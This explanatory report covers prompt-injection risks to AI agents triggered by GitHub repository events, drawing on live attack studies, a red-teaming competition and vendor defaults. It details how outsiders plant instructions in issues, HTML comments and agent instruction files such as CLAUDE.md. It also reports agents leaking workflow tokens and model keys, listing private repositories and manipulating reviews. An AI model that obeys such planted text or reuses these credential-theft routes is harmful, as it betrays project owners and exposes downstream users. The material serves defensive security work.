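# AI agents triggered by repository events: which actions are riskiest when outsiders can write the input

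## What is an agent that acts on repository events, and who can write what it reads?

A repository stores a software project's code, the history of every change to it and, usually, the discussion about it. Many open-source projects keep theirs on GitHub, a hosting service. When a repository event occurs, such as a new issue, a comment or a proposed change, a service called GitHub Actions can start a program. For most of the service's history, that program was a fixed script that ran tests or applied a label. Since 2025, projects have also used AI agents for this. An agent here is a language model with tools. It reads a task written in ordinary prose, decides which steps to take, and can run commands, edit files, post comments or change labels.

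Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made component for running such agents (Claude Code Action, Codex Action and Gemini CLI Action). *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran attacks against live GitHub automation, used GitHub's code search in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 automation files that refer to Anthropic's component, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. A project with several such files is counted several times, and a file that refers to an agent may still deny outsiders access to it.

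### From a stranger's issue to an agent's action

A project that receives more bug reports than its maintainers can sort might automate the labelling. GitHub calls a bug report or request an issue, and each issue has a title and a body of free text. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces what can happen after a stranger opens one, using a slightly simplified real case from openai/codex, the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent, where an automation file labelled new issues.

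That file is a workflow, stored in the repository, that defines which steps run when a given event occurs and which permissions they have. This one runs when someone opens an issue, so GitHub starts it as soon as the stranger submits the form, without anyone on the project having to look at the issue first.

A workflow consists of one or more jobs, each a series of steps run on a machine called a runner. The runner is normally a virtual machine that GitHub sets up for the job and then discards, though some projects use their own machines. The data and credentials that GitHub and the project put on the runner matter more than the kind of machine. Microsoft's threat intelligence team lists the repository's contents, the text of issues and pull requests, the workflow token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for outside services, though which of these are present depends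 on the configuration.

The workflow token (GITHUB_TOKEN on GitHub) is a temporary credential that lets a workflow act on its own repository. A step that holds it can post a comment or add a label and, if the token's permissions are wide enough, change the code. A secret is a stored credential that the project's owners make available to a workflow, such as a key for calling a language model at the project's expense or a token that can publish a new release. The stranger has neither kind of credential, but the labelling workflow needs a model key to run the agent and a token that can edit issues.

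The first job builds the prompt, the text the model receives. The maintainers have written a short template that asks for suitable labels in a fixed format, and GitHub pastes the title and body of the stranger's issue into it. OpenAI's component has a setting that controls which users may start the agent, and this workflow allows everyone. The agent reads the prompt on the runner and returns a list of labels. A short script in a second job then uses GitHub's command-line tool to attach each label to the issue.

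The stranger's text can do harm in two places. If the agent treats something in the issue as an instruction, it may misuse the tools it has on the runner, which Wang and colleagues call the prompt-to-agent path. In the path they call prompt-to-script, the agent changes nothing itself but returns a list that the stranger has influenced, and the script in the second job acts on it. In the labelling case this second path leads only to wrong labels, but the same setup can feed a script that does much more.

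Other agents follow the same sequence with different material. According to Microsoft, a code review agent reads a pull request's changed lines, title, description and comments, then posts its findings. Some configurations also allow it to edit files, commit the edits and propose its own changes, all from inside the runner.

### Which events an outsider can cause, and which words are theirs

An outsider is anyone who can open issues, comment or propose changes but has no write access to the repository. On a public project, that normally means anyone with a free account. Proposing a change takes a little more work than opening an issue or commenting. The outsider first makes a fork, a personal copy of the repository that they fully control, and edits the files there. They then open a pull request, which asks the project to merge the edits into its code.

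An outsider working in a fork controls more than the edited files. They name the branch (the separate line of work that holds the edits), write the message for each commit (a recorded change), and choose the author name and email address recorded with it. GitHub's security documentation page *Script injections* advises workflow authors to distrust all of these fields, along with titles and bodies. It singles out branch names and email addresses as the less obvious cases, since the rules on what they may contain are loose. Any of these fields can end up in a prompt if the workflow's author thought it would be useful to the agent.

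The agent also reads the files proposed in a pull request. Most are code for review, but the agent loads instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, as guidance from the project's owners, even though an outsider can add or change them in a pull request like any other file. Isbarov and colleagues add comments in the project's third-party dependencies and web pages that the agent fetches while it works, neither of which passes through the repository's public forms.

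A maintainer who looks at a GitHub issue page may not see everything the agent receives. Issues are written in a simple markup language, and the browser shows the formatted result, while the agent usually receives the raw text. Microsoft's team found an issue with instructions for the agent inside an HTML comment, which browsers do not display but the model received in full. This was one of several attempts the team observed in public repositories, against agents from more than one vendor. A quick look at the web page is therefore weak protection, even if it happens before the agent starts.

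Who can start an agent and who wrote what it reads are separate questions. Some components check who starts them. Claude Code Action, for example, has a setting that decides whether people without write access may do so. Such checks are rare. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 components in and around GitHub's marketplace for AI-assisted actions, and 21 of them, about 2 percent, offered an explicit control over who may call them. About three in ten of the 1,033 did not use a language model at all, so the share among real AI components is somewhat higher, but still small. Checking who starts an agent also doesn't control who wrote its input. When a maintainer asks an agent to look into a stranger's bug report, the maintainer passes the check and the stranger's text still goes into the prompt.

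Outsiders usually cannot supply the workflow itself, except through pull requests. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a new discussion, issue or comment starts a workflow only if the workflow file is already on the default branch, the project's main line of code. In these cases the outsider supplies only text, which the workflow handles as the maintainers wrote it to.

### Two triggers for one pull request

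A trigger is the name of an event as it appears in a workflow file. When an outsider proposes a change from a fork, a workflow can respond through either of two triggers, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. The names and the files that use them are nearly the same, but GitHub gives the workflow a different level of access depending on the trigger.

With `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, which contains the code as it would be if the project accepted the change. The outsider may have edited that file. As GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains, GitHub therefore assumes the file could be malicious and gives such runs from forks a read-only token and no other secrets. It can also hold the run until a maintainer approves it, mainly to prevent strangers from using up computing time. GitHub (2020) already described the read-only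 token as standard for forks of public repositories when it added separate settings for private ones.

With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, where only trusted people can change it, so it gives the workflow a token with write access and the project's secrets. GitHub designed the trigger for tasks that never run a stranger's code, such as labelling the stranger's pull request or posting a status report on it.

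| Trigger | Whose workflow file runs | Workflow token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | the one in the proposed change | read-only | none |
| `pull_request_target` | the one on the default branch | read and write, unless the workflow narrows it | available |
| `issues` and `issue_comment` | the one on the default branch | whatever the repository or workflow grants | available |

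The setting behind the last row depends partly on a repository's age. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), a review of recent attacks on the service, the workflow token still has write access by default in any repository created before February 2023.

A `pull_request_target` workflow becomes dangerous when it fetches the outsider's version of the code and runs any of it. Running the tests or installing the packages that the change lists is enough, since the outsider may have rewritten the files that control these commands. The outsider's code then runs with the project's credentials, an attack known as a "pwn request". Fiedler and Larson (2026), who work on security at the Python Software Foundation, trace real losses to this attack in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*. The malicious releases of the Ultralytics package in December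 2024 began with a `pull_request_target` workflow. So did a 2026 compromise of the security scanner Trivy, which exposed a publishing token and led to malicious releases of two other packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Fiedler and Larson do not blame careless maintainers, and point out that the unsafe version of such a workflow file differs from the safe one by a single line.

None of this needed an AI agent, but using one gives projects a reason to choose the more powerful trigger. An agent needs a key to call a model, the key is a secret, and `pull_request` withholds secrets from forks. A project that wants automatic review of strangers' changes must therefore provide the key some other way. In their experiments, Isbarov and colleagues used the published configurations unchanged, except that they had to switch Google's from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that the agent would have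 its secrets when a change came from a fork. Changes from a branch inside the same repository don't raise this problem, because their author already has write access. In private repositories, an administrator can also choose to send secrets and write tokens to runs from forks, according to documentation from the hosting company RunsOn.

In 2026 GitHub tightened two defaults that affect `pull_request_target`. The first change was to `actions/checkout`, the standard component for fetching code. GitHub (2026) announced in June that version 7 refuses the common forms of pwn request unless the workflow's author sets an option with "unsafe" in its name, and that older supported versions would do the same in July. The check covers code from a fork's pull request only when the workflow fetches it through this component, not with another command.

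GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced the second, stricter change. From 2 December 2026, public repositories would no longer run `pull_request_target` workflows unless their owners had a policy that permits them. GitHub had first planned the block for 2 November, and it rehearsed the block for two hours on each of two days between those dates so that projects could see what would break. Private and internal repositories are exempt, as is GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that organisations host themselves. The block builds on a wider set of controls that GitHub (2026) introduced in June, which let an organisation decide which events may start workflows and which people or roles may do so.

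These defaults block only one of several routes by which outsiders can reach an agent. The December policy does not affect the labelling workflow in openai/codex, which starts when someone opens an issue. The `issue_comment` trigger, which fires when anyone comments on an issue or a pull request, also stays open by default. Fiedler and Larson treat it as carrying the same risk as `pull_request_target` because it also runs workflows with the repository's token and secrets.

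GitHub's main condition for safe use also fits agents badly. Its documentation tells workflow authors who must fetch a stranger's code to make sure the workflow only inspects that code as data and never executes it. A fixed script that counts the changed lines meets this condition, and nothing in those lines can alter what the script does. An agent that reads the change and writes a review technically meets it too, but an agent receives its instructions by reading, so text in the change can alter what it does.

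### Persuasive text instead of valid code

Prompt injection means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the labelling example, the maintainers ask the model to choose labels for an issue, but the stranger who wrote the issue has included a request to do something else. The injection succeeds if the model follows that request. The stranger can do this without breaking into anything or exploiting a flaw in GitHub's software.

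This attack resembles an older one called script injection. Workflow authors can put a placeholder for event text in a shell script, which is a list of commands for the runner's operating system. GitHub replaces the placeholder with the text before the shell reads the script, without adding quotation marks or other protection. If a pull request's title contains the right punctuation in the right place, the shell treats the title as ending there and runs the rest as a new command.

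Fiedler and Larson describe a case from April 2026 in which this happened to elementary-data, a Python package. One of the project's workflows put comment text straight into a shell script. An attacker wrote a single comment on a pull request, and the commands in it ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and a release tag, and the project's release automation then published the result to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages.

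For script injection to work, the attacker's text must be valid code for the particular shell and fit the exact place where it is inserted. A misplaced quotation mark causes an error and gives the attacker no access. The workflow can reliably prevent injection by passing the title to the script as the value of a variable. As long as the script treats it only as a value, the shell never parses the title as code.

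Prompt injection requires what Wang and colleagues call semantic influence, rather than syntactically valid code. The attacker has to write something the model will act on, but can use any language and almost any phrasing, and can try again with different wording. There is no equivalent of the shell variable, because a model receives both the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue as text. Marking the untrusted part and adding a warning to the prompt can make the model less likely to obey it, but they don't provide the guarantee that a shell gives. The attack is harder in one respect, because the same text may work on one model and fail on another.

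Both attacks can also occur in one workflow. In the openai/codex example, the script in the second job receives the labels through a variable, which is the standard defence against script injection. This stops a label from running as a command, but a stranger can still influence which labels the model chooses.

### The attacker

Throughout this report, the attacker is an outsider with a free account and no special access. Isbarov and colleagues assume the attacker can only submit content through the public forms, and cannot push code to the main branch, read secrets or use an administrator's credentials. Wang and colleagues assume much the same, and also rule out stolen maintainer accounts and break-ins at GitHub, the model's provider or the runner. Any power the attacker gains must therefore come from the agent or the workflow around it.

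In a public repository the workflow file is also public, so an attacker with only a free account can read which events start the agent, how the maintainers worded the prompt, which tools they allowed and where the output goes before submitting anything. The attacker can also easily rehearse on a fork. Microsoft's team saw someone submit crafted issues to a fork of a large documentation project, and believes the person was testing which texts worked.

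Isbarov and colleagues study only agents that start without anyone's approval. If a maintainer has to approve every run, refusing a run stops the attack, but approving it leaves the agent just as exposed, because the prompt still contains the same text.

Wang and colleagues give some idea of how many projects such an attacker could reach. They collected 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted components from 10,792 repositories and searched them with a program that traces untrusted text from the event to the agent and into later scripts. The program flagged 519 possible weaknesses. They confirmed 496 of these as exploitable under their assumptions, about one for every 27 workflows, and 343 of the 496 were previously unknown. The true number is probably higher, because they checked the flagged cases for false alarms but could not count weaknesses the program missed.

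## How often do current agents obey instructions planted by an outsider?

On many projects, an outsider can write text that an agent will read, but the text does harm only if the agent follows it. How often that happens depends on the model and on where the outsider puts the text. In live tests on GitHub, most models refused instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, but most obeyed equivalent instructions in a file that looked like guidance from the project's owners.

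### Attacks on real workflows in throwaway repositories

Isbarov and colleagues ran these tests with GitInject, a program they built to attack agents on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a new public repository and adds a workflow, some source code and the credentials the workflow needs. It then opens an issue or pull request containing the planted instructions, and GitHub starts the workflow as it would on any other project. After the workflow finishes, GitInject checks what changed, such as whether a credential now appears in a public comment, and then deletes the repository. All the repositories and credentials belonged to the researchers.

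Planted text cannot influence this kind of check the way it might influence a second model judging whether the attack had worked. But some attacks tried to make a code reviewer overlook a flaw, which would leave no comment to look up. The researchers used a model to judge those attacks, then read every verdict themselves.

The tests covered eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Cline's agent ran on OpenAI's models. Some attacks didn't apply to every workflow, since an agent that only reviews pull requests never reads an issue. Of the remaining 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded. Stealing credentials worked in five of ten combinations, manipulating a review in five of six, uncovering private information in one of three, and running up the owner's bill for model use in all four. In the one successful attack on private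 information, an issue led Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories in public.

The researchers tried most combinations with three models and counted a combination as a success if any of the three complied, so 15 out of 23 is not the share of the time that agents obey. In seven of the 15 successful combinations, the newest of the three models did not comply in any run.

### The same instructions by two routes

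The results for individual models are more informative, and they differ sharply depending on where the outsider puts the instructions. The outsider can write them in the text of an issue or pull request, which the workflow pastes into the prompt, or add an agent instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, to the proposed change. The agent loads that file along with the code it is about to review, before anyone on the project has accepted the change.

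The table shows, for each route, how many attacks each model followed. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. The table leaves out Cline's workflow and the attacks meant to run up the owner's bill.

| Model | Followed in issue or pull request text | Followed in an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
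| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in issue or pull request text, but seven of the nine followed both attacks in an instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks through both routes, though Opus 4.7 did follow the attack that runs up the owner's bill, which asks only for more of the agent's normal work.

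The two columns don't cover the same set of attacks, so the researchers also compared identical instructions placed in an instruction file and in pull request text. They made 14 such comparisons, two for each of the seven models that had followed an instruction file. The instructions worked only in the file in ten comparisons, and in both places in the other four.

One comparison tested whether agents would retrieve the key that a project uses to call Google's models. Google's agent software hides this key from the commands that the agent runs, but a command can still recover it from the process that started it. None of the three Gemini models retrieved the key in five attempts each when the pull request's text asked for it, but all three retrieved it every time when the same instruction was in GEMINI.md.

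### Why the file carries the owners' authority

Maintainers write an agent instruction file to tell agents things like how to run the project's tests or which style to follow. Because agents are meant to act on this file, the software around the model loads it before the review begins and gives it more authority than ordinary text. Google's command-line agent loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and OpenAI's searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md. Anthropic's component instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

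The software finds instruction files such as CLAUDE.md by their name and location. Before an agent reviews a pull request, the checkout step copies the project to the runner as it would look with the change accepted. If the outsider has added a CLAUDE.md, it will be where the owners' file would be. The software then gives its contents to the model as the owners' guidance, with no sign that a stranger wrote them. Models can be trained to distrust requests in a stranger's pull request, but that training doesn't help much when the software has already marked the text as trustworthy.

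Isbarov and colleagues expect the problem to outlast individual fixes. Owners need a way to give the agent their real conventions, and a file that the agent could disregard would not work. Providers also keep adding kinds of files that can carry instructions. During the study, these grew from plain text files to include custom commands and custom tools, which the researchers did not test. A project that blocks today's list of file names may therefore miss a file that the next version of the same agent loads.

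Malicious instruction files had already worked against coding assistants in a developer's editor. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a test in which such files led GitHub Copilot and Cursor to run harmful commands with a success rate of up to 84 percent. The developer in that scenario was present and had adopted the file from a public collection, whereas on GitHub the file arrives with an outsider's change and the agent reads it unattended.

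An outsider's file can still direct the agent under `pull_request`, the safer of the two pull request triggers. This trigger keeps an outsider's code away from the project's credentials, but the agent holds whatever credentials the run has. The attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's review workflows used `pull_request`, but the theft of Google's model key required `pull_request_target`. On real projects, an outsider working from a fork can attack a `pull_request` workflow this way only if the project has another way to give the agent its model key.

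### Other wordings and other platforms

Every attack on GitHub worked either five times out of five or not at all, which is odd because language models usually vary from run to run. To check whether the results were an accident of wording, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route, then ran every paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in CLAUDE.md worked, and all 20 in pull request text failed.

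For this model, the route mattered far more than the phrasing. But the check covers only one model and one workflow. Paraphrasing is also a mild test, because a determined attacker whose idea fails will try a different idea instead of just rewording it.

The researchers also tried two of the attacks on Claude with GitLab, another code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both attacks worked in all five runs on both platforms when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md. When the instructions were in pull request text, both attacks failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked in all five runs and the manipulated review worked in one.

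The Hugging Face agent probably does not separate a stranger's text from the owners' configuration, so both carry the same authority. Isbarov and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since they did not look inside the agent. If so, a model's resistance on one platform may not carry over to another, even for an attack as simple as a request in a pull request. The researchers wrote the GitLab workflow themselves, so the result does not apply to GitLab's own agent product.

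### What simulated tests miss

Running attacks on live infrastructure is slow, and most research on prompt injection uses simulations. In a simulation, the model outputs a command and the test program returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues adapted their attacks to three well-known simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the simulated results with what had happened on GitHub. They could compare 69 cases, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. On GitHub, 14 of these attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

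AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 successful attacks (71 percent) and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14. They still agreed with the live results in about 80 percent of cases, more often than AgentDojo did, because most attacks failed.

The simulators missed attacks because they had no realistic runner. For example, the standard checkout component saves the workflow token by default in a settings file inside the project's folder. On GitHub, an agent that follows an instruction to read this file finds a working credential. In the simulation, the file does not exist, so the command returns nothing and the benchmark records a failed attack even though the model obeyed. The simulators also raised false alarms. A real runner may hide a credential from the agent's commands or block connections to outside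 servers, so an attack that succeeds in a simulator without these barriers can fail on GitHub.

GitHub's own rules can also block an attack. In one attack, an outsider submits a failing test whose error message contains instructions, which a workflow for repairing failed tests would pass to an agent. When researchers ran the attack from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs, which would have delivered that code to everyone who relied on the label. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub omits for forks a piece of information that the workflow checked before running. A simulator would have missed this and reported a serious vulnerability that no outsider could exploit.

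The miss rates of 71 to 100 percent may not be typical of simulated tests, because the researchers chose six of the ten attack tasks for their dependence on details of a live runner. None of the three benchmarks was designed to imitate GitHub, and a benchmark that was could do much better. The comparison still gives projects a reason to test the safety of their own workflows in a disposable copy of the real setup.

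### How far five runs can be trusted

The researchers calculate that an attack that fails in all five trials could still have a true success rate of up to 43 percent, and one that succeeds in all five could have a rate as low as 57 percent. A zero in the table therefore means that a particular attack did not work under the conditions tested, but it might still work occasionally.

All three developers have also released newer models since the study, and Isbarov and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the affected providers, who may have changed their software in response. Within the study, newer models did not always do better. The latest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted the instruction files that their predecessors had followed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable of the three Gemini models, followed both.

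### What persistent attackers achieved

GitInject replays a small set of fixed attacks, so it can't measure what attackers can achieve when they keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

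Each participant controlled one piece of content that an agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in code. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios involved coding agents, some of them reviewing pull requests like those on GitHub.

The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or roughly 3 percent, succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 percent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 percent). The success rate against coding agents was 2.5 percent, lower than against agents that used other tools or operated a computer's screen. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance, which depended more on who had trained it.

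Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested in both studies. In the competition, about 1 percent of attempts against each model succeeded, even though the attackers were people looking for weak points. In GitInject, both models followed every attack in CLAUDE.md in every run. The studies use different tasks and definitions of success, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a gap this wide suggests that a model can be very hard to fool with ordinary content and yet obey a file that its software presents as the owners' guidance.

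Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. Real attackers often lack these advantages, but the difference is smaller than usual on GitHub, where anyone can read the prompt and the permitted tools in a public workflow file.

The secrecy requirement, by contrast, lowers the official rates, because an agent that performed the harmful action but mentioned it in its final message counted as a failed attack. Counting those cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, nearly twice its official rate, and the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so 1 to 3 percent of the time. These higher figures are the relevant ones for agents that run unattended in a workflow, since there may be nobody to read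 the final message until the damage is done.

A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. Participants eventually found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

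Some attacks that beat one model also worked on others. When the organisers replayed the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 percent worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes to its wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who does not know which model a project uses could therefore develop an attack against a resistant model and expect it to work on many others.

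### Results for newer models

Developers now report a new model's resistance to prompt injection in its system card, the document on testing and risks released with it. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, also describes a test of coding agents with 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, down from 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

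Claude Opus 5 improved further on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for Mythos 5, 2.8 percent for Fable 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists prompt injection among the areas where Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective, and criticises Anthropic for placing such setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic's own summary describes Mythos 5 as about as vulnerable to attacks on agents as two earlier models, which is a more modest claim than its benchmark record suggests. A model can improve on one test and get worse on another, so a project has reason to look for results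 on tasks similar to its own.

The percentages for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describe models that Anthropic has already replaced twice. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came first, and Anthropic announced their successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Gray Swan's benchmark measures whether a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads for a task. In GitInject, the most serious danger came from the agent's own software presenting an outsider's instruction file to the model as guidance from the owners. A score of 2 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark is little evidence of how a model would respond in that situation.

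### What a designer may assume

Workflow designers can expect a recent model to refuse most, but not all, of the instructions that a stranger writes in an issue or pull request. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the rate for the most resistant model in the competition, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and 100 strange issues would attract attention on most projects. But an attacker can test attempts on a private copy of the workflow with the same model and submit only the version that worked.

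Designers should make a more pessimistic assumption about agent instruction files, which is that the agent will obey any such file an outsider can place where the agent's software looks for one. Two of the nine models in GitInject resisted these files, but that result rests on two attacks and five runs each, and the next model a project adopts may not resist them.

A project can also switch models after the workflow's designer has finished, perhaps to a cheaper one for a simple job such as labelling. GPT-4o mini, the weakest performer in the table, followed every attack it received by either route. If a workflow is safe only because its model refuses planted instructions, switching models can make it unsafe even if its permissions and tools stay the same.

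## What tools do these agents hold, and what makes one action riskier than another?

If a workflow's designer cannot rely on the model to refuse planted instructions, the harm an outsider can cause depends on what the agent can do. Of the 1,033 AI components that Wang and colleagues examined, 572 typically just return text from a language model, and 160 are agents that can edit files, run commands, post comments or otherwise act on the project. The components from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among these 160.

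### The usual tools

Some tools bring information to the agent. A file-reading tool can open the project's code and, unless restricted, other files on the runner. A search tool may also cover other repositories, including private ones if the agent's credential allows it. A tool that fetches web pages adds text from people outside the project. Fetching can also send information out, because the address the agent requests can contain data, which whoever runs the website will receive.

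Labelling and commenting change the project's public pages. Labels sort issues and pull requests and can trigger other automation. Comments appear under a bot account that readers associate with the project.

Tools that change code differ in how much of the project they affect. An edit affects only the copy of the project on the runner. Pushing a commit sends the change to a branch of the real repository. A pull request normally doesn't change the main branch until someone merges it.

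An agent with a shell can do much of what the other tools allow by running commands on the runner. These commands can read files, fetch pages and, if they can access a token, post comments or push code through GitHub's command-line program. Leaving commenting off the agent's list of tools therefore probably won't stop it from commenting if its shell is unrestricted.

Even a few ordinary tools can be enough for an attack. Microsoft's team saw someone testing planted issues on a fork of a documentation project, where the agent had tools only for searching the repository, reading files and opening pull requests. One issue, disguised as a feature request, gave the agent step-by-step instructions. The agent found the right documentation page, added an invisible image tag containing a script, and opened a pull request with the change. If someone had merged it, the script would have run in the browser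 of anyone who read that page and sent their login session to the attacker.

### What five published workflows allow

Isbarov and colleagues recorded which tools the agent could use in each workflow they attacked, and whether the checkout step left the workflow token on the runner's disk. All five GitHub workflows came from the vendors' published examples.

| Workflow | Trigger in the tests | What the agent may use | Does checkout leave the token on disk? |
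|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, pull request review | `pull_request` | Commands to view a pull request, view its changes and comment on it, plus a tool for comments on single lines | Yes |
| Claude, issue triage | `issues` | Unrestricted tools | Yes |
| Codex, pull request review | `pull_request` | Whatever Codex's default sandbox permits | Yes |
| Gemini, assistant | `pull_request_target` | Five shell commands that print or search text | No |
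| Cline, assistant | `issue_comment` | Unrestricted tools | Yes |

A longer list of allowed tools did not mean that more attacks succeeded. Claude's review workflow has the shortest list, yet a planted CLAUDE.md file got two of the three Claude models to publish the workflow token. The list covers commands and comments, but Claude Code reads files through a separate built-in tool. The triage workflow let anyone start an agent with unrestricted tools, yet both attacks on it failed. An issue cannot include an instruction file, and all three models refused to do what the issue's text asked. Only those refusals stopped the attacks, and a model that complied could have used every tool on the runner.

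Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox blocks network access unless the owner turns it on. The agent can still read files, including the one where the checkout step saves the token. In the tests, the agent could not send the token directly to an outside server, but it could include the token in its review, which then appeared as a public comment.

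Cline's workflow combined unrestricted tools with the loosest trigger, since anyone could start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. The workflow publicly listed its owner's private repositories.

### What the vendors' defaults are now

Anthropic's component has stricter defaults than its triage example. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a run fails unless the person who triggered the issue or pull request event has write access. Owners can name exceptions, but they must then supply their own token. The component also rejects other bots unless the owner lists them, which keeps bots from triggering the agent in a loop. An agent started from a plain written prompt can't use a shell or GitHub's interface until the owner grants each tool. If the prompt instead calls a skill (a packaged set of instructions), the skill can include its own list of permitted tools.

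A project that copies an example gets the example's settings, whatever the defaults are. The triage workflow in the table opened the agent to everyone because Anthropic's published example did. Settings also differ between samples in the current documentation. The code review sample gives the workflow token read access to code, issues and pull requests, and gives the agent one tool, for commenting on lines of code. The sample that answers mentions of Claude gives the token write access to all three. Both leave the checkout step at its default, which stores the token.

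Some of the agent's authority does not appear in the workflow file. By default, Anthropic's component acts through a GitHub App, an account that owners install once and that serves every Claude feature connected to GitHub. Installing the app grants the write access to code, issues and pull requests that the component uses. It also grants write access to workflow files, repository hooks and several other things that the component does not use. GitHub does not let owners accept only some of these permissions. Anthropic advises organisations that want to grant less access to create their own app with the three permissions the component needs.

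OpenAI's component likewise accepts only users with write access by default. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a second default that removes administrator rights on the runner before the agent starts, for the rest of the job. With those rights, the agent could read the memory of other programs, including one that holds the model key. Owners have to switch this default off on Windows runners. OpenAI also warns against relying on read-only mode alone to protect secrets, because that mode stops the agent from changing files or using the network but leaves it with elevated rights.

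In OpenAI's sample review workflow, the agent writes its findings in one job and a second job posts them as a comment. But the agent's job still has a token with write access to pull requests, even though that job posts nothing, and the checkout step saves the token where the agent can read it. Runs from forks get a read-only token, so the extra permission matters for changes from the project's own branches.

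Google's workflow was the only one of the five whose checkout step did not save the token. Google and Cline may have changed their examples since Isbarov and colleagues tested them.

### Credentials that nobody meant to give the agent

A list of tools does not show which credentials an agent can reach. Some credentials are on the runner for other purposes, and an agent that can read files or run commands may find them.

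The checkout step saves the workflow token so that later steps can fetch or push code without logging in again. The saved copy is encoded in a standard way but not encrypted, so anyone who sees it can recover the token. One line in the workflow file turns off this saving, but other copies of the token may remain. Google's workflow included that line, and a planted GEMINI.md file still led the agent to a workflow token in the runner's temporary folder. The five commands the agent was allowed to run could only print and search text, but stealing a credential required little more than that.

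The model key is harder to keep from an agent because the program that runs the agent needs the key for every call to the model. Programs often receive keys as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. On Linux, any process with the right access can read a running program's variables from a special file.

Microsoft found that Claude Code protected this file from one tool but not another. When a workflow allowed people without write access to start the agent, Claude Code ran shell commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed. The file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's own program, where the model key was still present. In a lab test, a planted instruction led the agent to read the key from the file. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by blocking the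 tool from reading some sensitive system files.

Until that fix, allowing file reading but not shell commands was the riskier choice for this particular key, though a maintainer might reasonably have thought it the cautious one.

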